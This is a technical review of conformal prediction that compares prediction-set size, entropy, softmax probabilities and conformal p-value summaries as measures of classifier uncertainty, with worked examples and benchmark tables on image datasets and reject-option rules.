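Ye and colleagues also compared set size with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. They converted the entropy of InternLM-7B's probabilities into an equivalent number of options. Averaged over the five tasks, this number was 3.40, and the conformal sets had 3.41 labels. But sets sized by entropy contained the correct answer 83.4% of the time on general knowledge and 96.3% on commonsense inference, while conformal coverage stayed between 90.1% and 93.3%. Entropy ignores which option is correct, so it stays the same if a model's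 probabilities are shuffled among the options. Conformal calibration uses the correct answers, which gives average set size a real advantage over entropy. However, calibration sets one threshold for the whole task, so it does not correct the probabilities on any particular question.

The approach is harder to apply to free-form answers. When Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and built sets from them, coverage fell to between 76.5% and 88.9%, because the samples sometimes contained no correct answer. Later work on language models has continued to use average set size as a measure. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which bases its nonconformity scores on a model's internal representations, compares scores by the average size of their sets at similar miss rates. It justifies this with a bound that links set size to entropy.

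### An upper bound on entropy

For a distribution with probabilities p, Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p log p.

The entropy of a label distribution is zero when one label is certain and log K when K labels are equally likely. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the label once the input is known. It uses the true label probabilities, so it measures how predictable the labels are, not how good the classifier is.

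Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024) derived the bound in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*. They noticed that a prediction set is equivalent to list decoding in communication theory, where the receiver of a noisy message returns a list of candidate messages. This let them adapt Fano's inequality, which relates entropy to the probability of error.

Suppose someone wants to learn the true label and already has the prediction set. They can first ask whether the set contains the label. The answer is worth at most h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) nats. If it is yes, finding the label takes at most the logarithm of the set size. If it is no, it takes at most the logarithm of the number of labels outside the set. Adding these up gives

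H(Y | X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[log(K − |C|) given a miss] + (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · E[log |C| given a hit],

where |C| is the set size, K the number of labels and n the number of calibration cases. The bound requires α to be below 0.5, because h(α) stops rising there.

With ten labels, the greatest possible entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. For α = 0.10 and a large calibration set, the upper bound on entropy is 0.54 nats if every set has one label, 1.16 if every set has two, and 1.75 if every set has four. If the sets are small and their coverage is known, the labels must therefore be fairly predictable on average.

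Large sets do not similarly prove that uncertainty is high. Suppose a classifier returns nine of the ten labels at random for every input. Coverage is 90%, and the bound is 2.30 nats, exactly the value for labels that are pure chance. The bound would be the same even if a better classifier could predict every label without error.

This limits what *Beyond Surface Statistics* can conclude from the bound. The conditional entropy is the same for any two scores applied to the same questions. If one score gives smaller sets at the same coverage, its bound is tighter and it is the better score, but the questions are no more certain.

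Much of the literature treats average set size as a property of the method and calls it "inefficiency". Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derived a formula for it. The expected size depends on the error level, the number of calibration cases and the distribution of the nonconformity scores, which in turn depends on the classifier. The paper gives the example of a company that sells one quality-control system to many manufacturers. Each customer has its own error level and amount of labelled data, so each should expect a different average size from the same system. Comparing average sizes is therefore informative about uncertainty only when these other factors are held fixed.

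### When larger sets imply a more spread-out distribution

The entropy bound concerns an average over inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, a review by Simeone and Romano (2025), gives a result about individual inputs. The result assumes that the true label probabilities are known, so an input's optimal set is the set the oracle behind APS would return. If one input's optimal set is larger than another's at every error level, the first input's label distribution is more spread out, and its entropy is at least as high.

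For example, one input might have label probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the first input and 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the second. The first input's total is never higher, so it never needs fewer labels to reach a target. The second distribution therefore majorizes the first, which means its entropy can't be higher. The entropies are 1.03 nats for the first and 0.80 for the second.

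The condition "at every error level" matters because the input with the larger prediction set at one level can have the smaller set at another. The table shows two photographs with known label probabilities.

| Photograph | Label probabilities | Labels needed for 50% | Labels needed for 90% | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

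Photograph B has the larger set at 50% coverage, but photograph A does at 90%, so the ordering result doesn't apply to this pair. A user who looks at only one coverage level can't tell whether the result applies, because they don't see the set sizes at the other levels.

### Set size as a measure of information gained

Zhang and Bates (October 2026) make the most developed theoretical case that set size measures uncertainty. They ask how much average set size falls when the classifier gets more information about each input, and whether this reduction is a proper measure of the information.

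They start by defining a loss for prediction sets. The loss is 1 for each label in the set, plus 1/λ if the set misses the true label, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a miss adds as much loss as ten labels. Including a label with probability p adds 1 to the loss from set size and lowers the expected loss from a miss by p/λ, so the label is worth including if p is at least λ.

If the photograph's probabilities in the worked example (0.48, 0.25, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.04) are correct and λ = 0.1, the best set contains the first three labels. The three labels add 3 to the loss, and the remaining 0.13 chance of a miss adds 1.3, for a total of 4.3. Adding weasel, at 0.09, would raise the total to 4.4, and dropping mink, at 0.14, would raise it to 4.7. The best set is the LAC set with a cutoff of λ, computed from the true probabilities.

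Zhang and Bates call the lowest expected cost the conformal entropy, H_λ. Each label adds 1 to the cost if it is in the set and p/λ if it is not, whichever is smaller, so for a single input

H_λ = Σ min(1, p/λ).

If λ varies evenly from 0 to 1, a label with probability p contributes p − p log p on average. These contributions sum to 1 + H, where H is the Shannon entropy. The 1 cancels in the difference between two entropies, so the Shannon information that a new feature provides equals the drop in conformal entropy, averaged over λ.

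For example, suppose a blurred photograph leaves four animals equally likely, and a sharp version narrows them down to two equally likely ones. With λ = 0.25, the conformal entropy falls from 4 to 2. With λ = 0.5, it is 2 for both versions. Averaged over all λ, the drop is 0.69 nats, or log 2, the Shannon information gained by halving the number of equally likely options.

Real users don't know the true probabilities, but they can measure Δ, the fall in average LAC set size when the target coverage stays the same. Zhang and Bates proved that

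I(λ₂) − D₂ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₂ ≤ Δ ≤ I(λ₁) + D₁ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₁.

Subscript 1 marks the classifier without the extra information, and subscript 2 marks the classifier with it. λ₁ and λ₂ are their calibrated cutoffs, ε₁ and ε₂ are their miss rates, and I(λ) is the drop in conformal entropy at λ. D₁ and D₂ are the extra loss from using each classifier's probabilities instead of the true ones. On average over calibration sets, the miss-rate terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n if the cutoffs are not too erratic.

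The proof relies on equal coverage. Expected cost is average size plus the miss rate divided by λ, so with λ and the miss rate fixed, cost changes only when average size changes. The bound is two-sided because each classifier has its own cutoff. For the blurred and sharp photographs, with perfect probabilities, the cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.5 and nothing is missed. The set size falls from 4 to 2, so Δ is 2. The bounds are 0 and 2, which are correct but far apart.

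A related theorem shows that a degraded feature, such as one with added noise, reduces set size no more than the original feature does, apart from similar error terms. Both results extend to APS with an additional error, which generally does not vanish as the calibration set grows because miss rates differ between inputs.

### Tests in 11 classification settings

Zhang and Bates tested the bounds on three synthetic datasets, four tabular datasets and four image benchmarks, including ImageNet. For the images, the basic information was a blurred copy and the extra information was the detail removed by blurring. Violations of the bounds shrank towards zero as the sample size grew. With few calibration cases and many labels, the bounds were too wide to be useful, and degraded features sometimes appeared more informative than the originals.

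The synthetic datasets provide the stronger test because their true probabilities are known. For the real datasets, Zhang and Bates had to use the classifier's own probabilities in place of the true ones, which sets the model-error terms to zero. They describe the results on real data as corroboration rather than strict validation.

They also used set size to choose features, starting with none and repeatedly adding the feature that reduced set size most. They compared this with choosing by Shannon information, by accuracy or at random. The table gives average LAC set sizes at 90% coverage over the whole sequence of choices.

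| Features chosen by | Synthetic data, 40 classes | CIFAR-100 | Capital letters, 26 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in LAC set size | 2.24 | 12.68 | 2.75 |
| Shannon information | 2.45 | 13.76 | 2.80 |
| Gain in accuracy | 3.61 | 12.87 | 2.88 |
| Random order | 3.05 | 14.24 | 4.46 |

Choosing features by set size gave the smallest sets, partly because set size was the quantity being optimised. More interestingly, it also gave a different order of features from choosing by Shannon information. On the synthetic dataset, a deliberately favourable case, the features chosen by set size gave a top-label accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 76.7% for those chosen by Shannon information.

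A simpler synthetic example explains the difference. Two features carried almost the same Shannon information, but one helped to tell rare classes apart and the other helped with common classes. The feature for rare classes reduced set size more at target coverages above 60%, and the feature for common classes reduced it more at lower coverages. Shannon information averages over all values of λ, while set size reflects only the values near the calibrated cutoffs. A user with a good reason to want 90% coverage may prefer the narrower measure, but its ranking of two features can depend on the error level.

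### From average sizes to a single set

The argument from equal coverage does not carry over to a single input, which is what a user who receives one prediction set wants to know about. Coverage under LAC is equal only on average, so two inputs can have very different chances of a miss. Photographs A and B show this even with perfect probabilities. At a LAC cutoff of 0.20, A's set has one label and misses the true label 40% of the time, while B's has two labels and misses it 10% of the time. Set size therefore ranks B as more uncertain. Conformal entropy, which also counts misses, is 1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3 for A and 2 + 0.1/0.2 = 2.5 for B, so it ranks A as more uncertain, as Shannon entropy does.

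In the calculation behind the averaging result, a label with probability p is in the LAC set for every cutoff up to p, so it adds p to the average size over all cutoffs. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the average size is exactly 1 for every input. Photograph A has five labels for cutoffs up to 0.10 and one label from there to 0.60, which gives 5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.50 = 1. For photograph B, the sum is 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.35 = 1. The difference in entropy between the two photographs therefore comes entirely from the penalty for misses, which a user who looks only at set size does not see.

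Randomised APS offers a fairer comparison because, with perfect probabilities, its miss rate is the same for every input. At 90% coverage, A's set is larger than B's, as their entropies would suggest. At 50% coverage, however, B's set is larger on average, so which input has the larger set still depends on the error level even when miss rates are equal.

Real classifiers also introduce errors. The terms D₁ and D₂ average the penalty for wrong probabilities over all inputs, so they can be small even if the classifier is badly wrong about a few. For example, if the classifier labels a fox squirrel a marmot with a probability of 0.91, the average hardly changes, but the prediction set contains only the wrong label. The theory does not determine how often such cases distort the ranking of individual inputs, so researchers have also compared set sizes with disagreement among human annotators and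 with rankings based directly on the softmax probabilities.

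## The view that set size discards information the classifier already had

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested how well set size ranks individual inputs compared with the softmax probabilities it came from, using several image classifiers. They argue that size at a single error level is a coarse summary of what the classifier computed, and that users can rank inputs better by looking at how the set changes across all error levels.

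### Why many inputs tie

A prediction set over K possible labels can contain 0 to K of them, so set size takes at most K + 1 values, or six when there are five labels. If a museum runs 1,000 photographs through a five-label classifier, at least 167 of them must have sets of the same size. Suppose 400 photographs have two labels each and a zoologist has time to look at 50 of them. Set size gives no basis for choosing among the 400, even though the classifier may have given its top label a probability of 0.75 on some and 0.45 on others.

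Ties in set size are most troublesome when there are few classes. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) raises this problem and tries a continuous measure, conformal confidence, which is the coverage level at which an input's set grows from one label to two. Karimi and Samavi proposed in 2023 to divide set size by the number of classes, with corrections for small calibration samples, but Chau and colleagues note that inputs tied on size stay tied after this rescaling.

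### Conformal p-values

Chau and colleagues work with a number for each label, the conformal p-value. For a candidate label y and n calibration cases, it is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

The worse a label fits the input, the lower its p-value. The prediction set at error level α contains exactly the labels whose p-values exceed α, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook. The list of p-values therefore determines the set at every error level, while one set shows only which p-values exceed a single α.

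The coverage guarantee means that, for any α chosen in advance, the true label's p-value is α or lower in at most a fraction α of cases. A label's p-value is not the probability that the label is correct, and the p-values for an input need not add up to one.

The 19 calibration photographs from the worked example can supply p-values for two new photographs, C and D, using the LAC score.

| Label | C: softmax probability | C: p-value | D: softmax probability | D: p-value |
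|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox squirrel | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| marmot | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| mink | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| weasel | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| beaver | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

For photograph C, marmot has a LAC score of 0.78. Two of the 19 calibration scores are at least that high (0.80 and 0.91), so marmot's p-value is (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15. At α = 0.10, the prediction sets for photographs C and D both contain fox squirrel and marmot. But marmot is a much stronger alternative to fox squirrel in D, and at α = 0.20 it drops out of C's set and stays in D's.

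### Three ways to summarise the p-values

To rank inputs, a user has to turn each list of p-values into one number. One option is unconfidence, the second-largest p-value, which is 0.15 for C and 0.25 for D. It equals one minus the conformal confidence, which Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk introduced in 1999. Another option is fuzziness, the sum of all the p-values except the largest, which is 0.30 for C and 0.45 for D. Chau and colleagues use these two quantities to compare inputs, whereas earlier researchers had mostly averaged them over many inputs to compare conformal methods.

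The third summary, generalised Hartley, comes from a branch of statistics called imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with sets of distributions. To compute it, replace the largest p-value with 1, sort the list from high to low as a₁, a₂, …, a_K, and set a_{K+1} to 0. Then

GH = Σ (a_j − a_{j+1}) · log₂ j.

The difference a_j − a_{j+1} is the length of the range of error levels at which the set has exactly j labels, so the formula averages the logarithm of set size over all error levels. The set for photograph C has five labels for α below 0.05, two from 0.05 to 0.15, and one above that, so its value is 0.05 × 2.32 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.22. The set for photograph D has five labels for α below 0.05, three from 0.05 to 0.10, and two from 0.10 to 0.25, so its value is 0.05 × 2.32 + 0.05 × 1.58 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.35.

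Chau and colleagues show that unconfidence and fuzziness are averages over error levels too, with different penalties for a set of j labels.

| Summary | Penalty for j labels | Photograph C | Photograph D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set size at α = 0.10 | none (one error level only) | 2 | 2 |
| Unconfidence | 1 if j is more than 1, otherwise 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Fuzziness | j − 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Generalised Hartley | log₂ j | 0.22 | 0.35 |

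The penalty determines how much labels with smaller p-values count. Fuzziness gives the fifth-largest p-value the same weight as the second-largest, generalised Hartley gives it about a third of that weight, and unconfidence gives it no weight.

Chau and colleagues link the p-values to imprecise probability by treating them as upper limits. They raise the largest p-value to 1, then require that no group of labels have a total probability above the largest p-value in the group. In photograph C, the four labels other than fox squirrel can then share at most 0.15, so the probability of fox squirrel lies between 0.85 and 1. The width of that range is the unconfidence, which is also the greatest possible distance between two permitted distributions. The permitted distributions need not include the true one. In this example they don't include the classifier's own, which gives fox squirrel a probability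 of 0.72.

Raising the largest p-value to 1 puts the top label in the set at every error level below 1, so an input that would have had an empty set gets a single label instead. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the warning an empty set can give, and the loss matters in one of their experiments.

### How much of this was already in the softmax probabilities

With LAC, a label's p-value depends only on its softmax probability and the calibration scores, and a higher probability never gives a lower p-value. Unconfidence therefore ranks inputs by their second-largest softmax probability, apart from some extra ties. With only two labels, all three summaries are equal and rank inputs by the top probability.

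With more labels, calibration changes how much each label other than the top one contributes to the uncertainty score. One minus the top probability is the sum of the other labels' probabilities, and fuzziness is the sum of their p-values. The p-values stretch some differences between these labels and compress others, depending on how often true labels in the calibration set had probabilities that low. Generalised Hartley also gives less weight to the less plausible ones. Any improvement over top probability must come from this reweighting, because the p-values contain no new information about the input.

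For the same reason, none of the summaries can reveal a confident mistake. With the 19 calibration cases, the clear fox squirrel photograph and the confidently misclassified one from the earlier table both have a p-value of 1 for the top label and 0.05 for each of the others, so every summary is the same for both.

### Ranking inputs by the chance of an error

Chau and colleagues tested the rankings with selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs. They used seven combinations of network and image dataset and left the networks' predictions unchanged. For each combination, they drew 5,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for evaluation, and repeated this ten times with different random splits. Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, had fewer images available, so they used 2,677 for calibration.

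For each ranking, they rejected images starting with the most uncertain and recorded the network's accuracy on the rest. The area under this accuracy-rejection curve, given here as a percentage, is the average accuracy as the share of rejected images rises from 0 to 90%. They broke ties at random, using the same random numbers for every ranking. When ranking by set size, they counted empty sets as having one label.

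The table shows the results with LAC. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of test photographs for ImageNet's thousand classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small images. Fashion-MNIST has small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Dataset and network | Size, α = 0.01 | Size, α = 0.10 | Top probability | Unconfidence | Fuzziness | Generalised Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 84.46 | 86.08 | 87.28 | 86.29 | 86.42 | 87.31 |
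| Caltech-101, ResNet-34 | 95.96 | 91.38 | 96.73 | 97.69 | 97.56 | 97.82 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 83.35 | 84.29 | 85.30 | 83.46 | 84.11 | 85.14 |
| ImageNetV2, ResNetv2-50 | 82.86 | 87.06 | 86.88 | 86.17 | 82.36 | 88.07 |
| ImageNetV2, ResNet-18 | 75.25 | 77.76 | 79.39 | 74.51 | 76.78 | 79.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 98.86 | 94.58 | 99.11 | 99.18 | 99.02 | 99.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 98.41 | 92.66 | 98.75 | 98.94 | 98.91 | 98.94 |

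Whether a one-point gap is large depends on the distance between a random ranking and a perfect one. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy was 68.8%, so rejecting images at random would score about 69. A perfect ranking, which rejects every error before any correct answer, would score about 94. Set size at α = 0.10 achieves roughly 69% of the possible improvement over random rejection, while top probability and generalised Hartley each achieve roughly 74%. Set size loses some of the classifier's information about errors here, but it keeps most of it.

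On Caltech-101 the loss is much greater. By the same calculation, size at α = 0.10 achieves little more than a quarter of the possible improvement, compared with 77% for top probability and 87% for generalised Hartley. The network was right 88.4% of the time, close to the target coverage of 90%, so most images probably got a single label and tied. Lowering α to 0.01 spreads the sizes out and raises the score from 91.38 to 95.96. But α = 0.01 was the worst of the three tested levels on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and both ImageNetV2 networks. A user who wants to rank inputs by size therefore has to find a suitable error level for each problem, and that level may differ from the one they want for coverage.

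On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.10, counting each empty set as one label made every set the same size, so size carried no information. When empty sets counted as zero, ranking by size did worse than random rejection. The scores fell to 89.69 on CIFAR-10 and 88.32 on Fashion-MNIST because the ranking rejected the confident single-label images first and kept those with empty sets.

Top probability beat size at α = 0.10 in six of the seven cases. The exception was ImageNetV2 with the ResNetv2-50 network, where size scored 87.06 and top probability 86.88. This may be because a thousand-class network spreads some probability over hundreds of irrelevant labels, which lowers its top probability but does not affect a count of the labels above LAC's cutoff. Entropy, which is more sensitive to those small probabilities, scored only 85.14. With the ResNet-18 network on the same photographs, however,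 top probability led size by 1.63 points.

Generalised Hartley beat all three tested set sizes in all seven cases. This is the study's strongest evidence that set size at a single level discards usable information. Generalised Hartley was also clearly ahead of top softmax probability on Caltech-101 and on ImageNetV2 with ResNetv2-50, slightly ahead on Fashion-MNIST, level on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and slightly behind in the other two cases.

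Part of the success on Caltech-101 does not depend on conformal prediction. Ranking those images by the second-largest softmax probability, without calibration, scored 97.68. That is 0.95 points above ranking by top probability and only 0.14 below generalised Hartley. The result for ResNetv2-50 on ImageNetV2 is more impressive, because generalised Hartley beat the best of three softmax rankings (entropy, top probability and second-largest probability) by 1.20 points, with a standard error of 0.07.

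Low-ranked labels mattered more than their small probabilities would suggest. Chau and colleagues tried another summary, which gives a set of j labels a penalty of 1 − 1/j, and cut it off after the fifth-ranked label. The labels ranked second to fifth supplied at least 93% of the summary's value on average. Yet dropping the rest lowered the score by 0.37 points on Tiny ImageNet and by 0.99 on ImageNetV2 with ResNet-18, with a drop in all ten splits.

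### The same test with other nonconformity scores

The case for p-values is much weaker with scores other than LAC. Chau and colleagues repeated the test with randomised APS, RAPS and SAPS, a related score that uses only the top probability and each label's rank. With all three, top probability beat all five of their p-value summaries on average in all seven cases. On Caltech-101, for instance, generalised Hartley fell from 97.82 with LAC to 94.42 with APS. The best summary with APS on that dataset was unconfidence, at 95.17, compared with 96.73 for top probability.

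This is partly expected. Under SAPS, the summaries depend only on the top probability and random numbers, so they can improve on the top probability only by luck. APS and RAPS use more of the probabilities, but they also add random numbers to the scores, which can reverse the order of two inputs.

Set size also did badly with these scores. Top probability beat APS size at α = 0.10 in every case. RAPS size on CIFAR-100 scored 73.95 at α = 0.01, only about five points better than random rejection. At such a strict level, the threshold is high enough that the fixed penalty on low-ranked labels tends to determine set size more than the image does, so most sets are about the same size.

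The best summary also depends on what a user wants to predict, since one that detects errors well may be worse at showing how severe they are. On Caltech-101 with LAC, generalised Hartley was much better than entropy at telling errors from correct answers. But entropy correlated more strongly (0.677 against 0.495) with log loss, which measures how little probability the network gave to the true label.

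All these comparisons use one trained network per case. The standard errors reflect the choice of images and the random tie-breaking, so they don't show whether a gap of a few tenths of a point would remain after retraining. Chau and colleagues claim only that the full list of p-values holds useful information that set size at one error level loses, not that the list is the best available measure of uncertainty.

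### Detecting images from a different source

Uncertainty rankings are also used to flag inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Chau and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 network on 5,000 ordinary test images, then mixed other ordinary images with an equal number of images from different datasets or altered versions of CIFAR-10. Some of the added images came from datasets with different classes, such as CIFAR-100, street-view house numbers and Fashion-MNIST. Others came from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs in the same ten classes, or were CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

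They measured how often a randomly chosen shifted image ranked as more uncertain than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative ranking scores 50%. The results with LAC were as follows.

| Ranking | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10.1 | House numbers | Fashion-MNIST | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size at α = 0.10, empty sets left empty | 29.62 | 46.57 | 19.51 | 17.15 | 41.38 |
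| Size at α = 0.10, empty sets given one label | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Size at α = 0.01 | 82.80 | 57.36 | 92.12 | 95.43 | 65.31 |
| Top probability | 85.51 | 59.89 | 92.08 | 94.08 | 68.55 |
| Fuzziness | 86.08 | 59.84 | 93.80 | 96.71 | 68.76 |
| Generalised Hartley | 86.24 | 60.08 | 93.34 | 95.72 | 68.93 |

Every LAC set at α = 0.10 had one label or none, as in the selective-prediction test on CIFAR-10. Filling the empty sets therefore made all the sets the same size, and the score was exactly 50%. The study's main comparison includes this result, but on its own it makes the sets look less informative than they were.

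The scores for the unfilled sets are far below 50% because shifted images got empty sets more often than ordinary images did, and the usual reading of size treats a smaller set as more certain. The sets therefore did separate the two groups, but in the reverse direction. Treating an empty set as the most uncertain outcome would raise the score from 17.15 to 82.85 on Fashion-MNIST and from 29.62 to 70.38 on CIFAR-100. Top probability would still score much higher, at 94.08 and 85.51, because an empty set does not show how far the top probability fell below the cutoff.

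At α = 0.01 no set was empty, and size became a good detector of the more distant shifts. It beat top probability by 1.35 points on Fashion-MNIST and nearly matched it on house numbers. Size from APS at the same error level scored even higher on Fashion-MNIST, at 96.59. At α = 0.10, the APS sizes also stayed above chance, with 65.12 on CIFAR-100 and 78.04 on Fashion-MNIST after filling. The complete failure at α = 0.10 is therefore specific to LAC with an accurate network and a loose error level.

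Generalised Hartley beat top probability on all the shifted collections, but by less than a point on all except house numbers and Fashion-MNIST. With APS and RAPS, unlike in the selective-prediction test, at least one p-value summary still beat top probability on four of the six benchmarks. With SAPS, none did. Chau and colleagues point out that the results for damaged images are flawed because a damaged copy of a calibration image could appear among the test images.

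P-values also distinguish cases less finely when calibration data are scarce, since n calibration cases allow only n + 1 distinct values. Chau and colleagues varied n for APS and averaged the results over the five shifted datasets. With 100 calibration cases, size at α = 0.01 scored 82.24% and unconfidence 81.40%. With 500 cases, unconfidence scored higher, at 83.00% to 82.17%, and it stayed ahead up to 5,000 cases. With only a hundred labelled cases, switching from size to unconfidence may bring no benefit.

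### The reply that size is readable and comes with a guarantee

A defender of set size can accept all these results and still prefer it, because a zoologist can use the answer "fox squirrel or marmot" but not a generalised Hartley value of 0.35. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls size a widely accepted proxy for how informative a set is, and describes a simple rule in which the user chooses the largest set size that would still be useful and defers any case with a larger set. A clinic that can run tests for three diagnoses but not for ten has a natural limit of this kind. Its costs depend on the number of labels, so set size is the right measure for it to use.

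Readability is a good reason to show people the prediction set but a weaker reason to rank cases by its size, because a system can rank cases by another measure and still show the set. The museum could send photographs to its zoologist in order of top probability or generalised Hartley measure and print the prediction set under each one.

The objection about ties also matters little for average set size, because averages over thousands of inputs can differ by small fractions of a label even if most individual inputs tie. Zhang and Bates use the fall in average size to measure how much information a feature adds, so they don't need size to distinguish one input from another.

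The guarantee concerns only marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. As *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) points out, a user who trusts the small sets and checks the large ones is selecting cases, and the average may not hold among those selected. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) attributes any higher accuracy of single-label sets to the network's own uncertainty estimate, not to the conformal procedure.

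Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a p-value that restores coverage after selection by comparing a selected case only with the calibration cases that pass the same selection. If 300 of 1,000 calibration cases pass, the p-value's denominator is 301 instead of 1,001, and the resulting sets reach the target coverage among selected cases. The correction also works when cases are selected by top probability, so it gives set size no advantage. The p-values also keep the ordinary coverage guarantee at every error level, as long as the user fixes the level before seeing the case. Like set size, a single number computed from them for ranking has no guarantee of its own.

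A ranking by confidence can also have a guarantee, though about a different quantity. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compared conformal sets with selective prediction on MASSIVE, a benchmark for classifying users' queries by intent. At α = 0.10, the conformal sets contained the right intent 90.4% of the time and had 1.67 labels on average. Selective prediction at the same level answered 94.0% of the queries with one label each and guaranteed an error rate of 6.3%. On a second benchmark with 20 classes, conformal sets at α = 0.20 averaged 4.77 labels. The paper describes the guarantees as complementary, since one concerns whether a set contains the answer and the other concerns how often a single answer is wrong. The guarantee about single answers is more relevant to a system that must act on one label, but the set may be more useful to a person who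 can work through a short list.

A system can use both top probability and prediction sets. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) rejects uncertain cases in a first stage and builds prediction sets only for the rest, with guarantees that apply to the accepted cases. The first stage could use top probability, which ranks most of these images better than set size does, and the second stage would still give the user a readable list of labels.

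## The view that only a single-label set should count as a prediction

A user can accept or reject each prediction set instead of ranking inputs. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) accept a set as an answer only if it has exactly one label. They apply this rule to problems with two classes, where it is easy to defend because a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" gives a doctor no new information and an empty set gives no answer. The important measures are then how many cases get an answer and how often those answers are wrong.

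### Chow's rule

Engineers worked on classifiers that could decline to answer long before conformal prediction existed. C. K. Chow studied them in 1957 for character recognition, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for choosing which cases to reject. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Answering with the most probable label has an expected loss of one minus that label's probability, so Chow's rule is to reject whenever the top probability is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and c = 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" if that label's probability is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

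Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the reject rate changes with the cutoff, without counting errors. The classifier is wrong on a case right at the cutoff with probability c, so each further rejection removes a known amount of error. This calculation requires correct probabilities, whereas conformal calibration offers an error rate without that assumption.

*Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) gives an example in which each input is a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its label is positive with probability x. A classifier that always answers is wrong at least 25% of the time. To keep wrong answers to 4% of all inputs, the best rule answers only when x is below 0.2 or above 0.8, which covers 40% of the inputs. Of the answers it gives, 10% are wrong (0.04/0.40).

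### The error rate among accepted cases

With two classes, an empty set always misses the true label and a two-label set never does. Only a single-label set can be right or wrong. The error level is therefore

α = share empty + share single-label × σ,

where σ is the error rate among single-label sets. Solving for σ gives

σ = (α − share empty) / share single-label.

With 1,000 scans and α = 0.05, 50 sets miss the true label. If 600 sets have one label and the other 400 have both labels, all 50 misses are among the 600, and 8.3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If 20 of the 400 rejected sets are instead empty, they account for 20 of the misses, which leaves 30 wrong answers among the 600, or 5%.

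Coverage is 95% in both examples, but accuracy on the accepted cases is 95% only in the second. Every two-label set counts as a success for coverage even though it gives the user no answer, so the misses are concentrated in the other sets. Coverage equals accuracy on the accepted cases only when a share α of the rejected cases have empty sets, as 20 out of 400 do in the second example.

*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic that orders more tests for patients whose prediction sets contain both "healthy" and "sick". The relevant error rate is the one among patients who get no further tests.

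*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to control this rate for any number of classes. For each new case, the method finds the lowest error level at which the prediction set has at most one label. This level is the second-largest of the labels' p-values. Suppose it is 0.03 or less for 600 of 1,000 cases. The method can then report those 600 sets at an error level of 0.03 instead of 0.05. At that level, about 30 misses are expected among all 1,000 cases, and 30 is 5% of 600. In general, the method sets the error level to α times the share of cases it reports, and it reports as many cases as this allows. It can be too cautious when few cases qualify. Solomon and colleagues instead optimise the choice of cases and sets together, giving more weight to small sets.

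### How the error rate changes with the error level

Gangrade and colleagues' example also applies to prediction sets. With perfect probabilities and a large calibration set, the LAC cutoff is the square root of α, which determines the shares.

| α | LAC cutoff | Two labels | One label | Empty | Error rate among single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
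| 0.16 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 10% |

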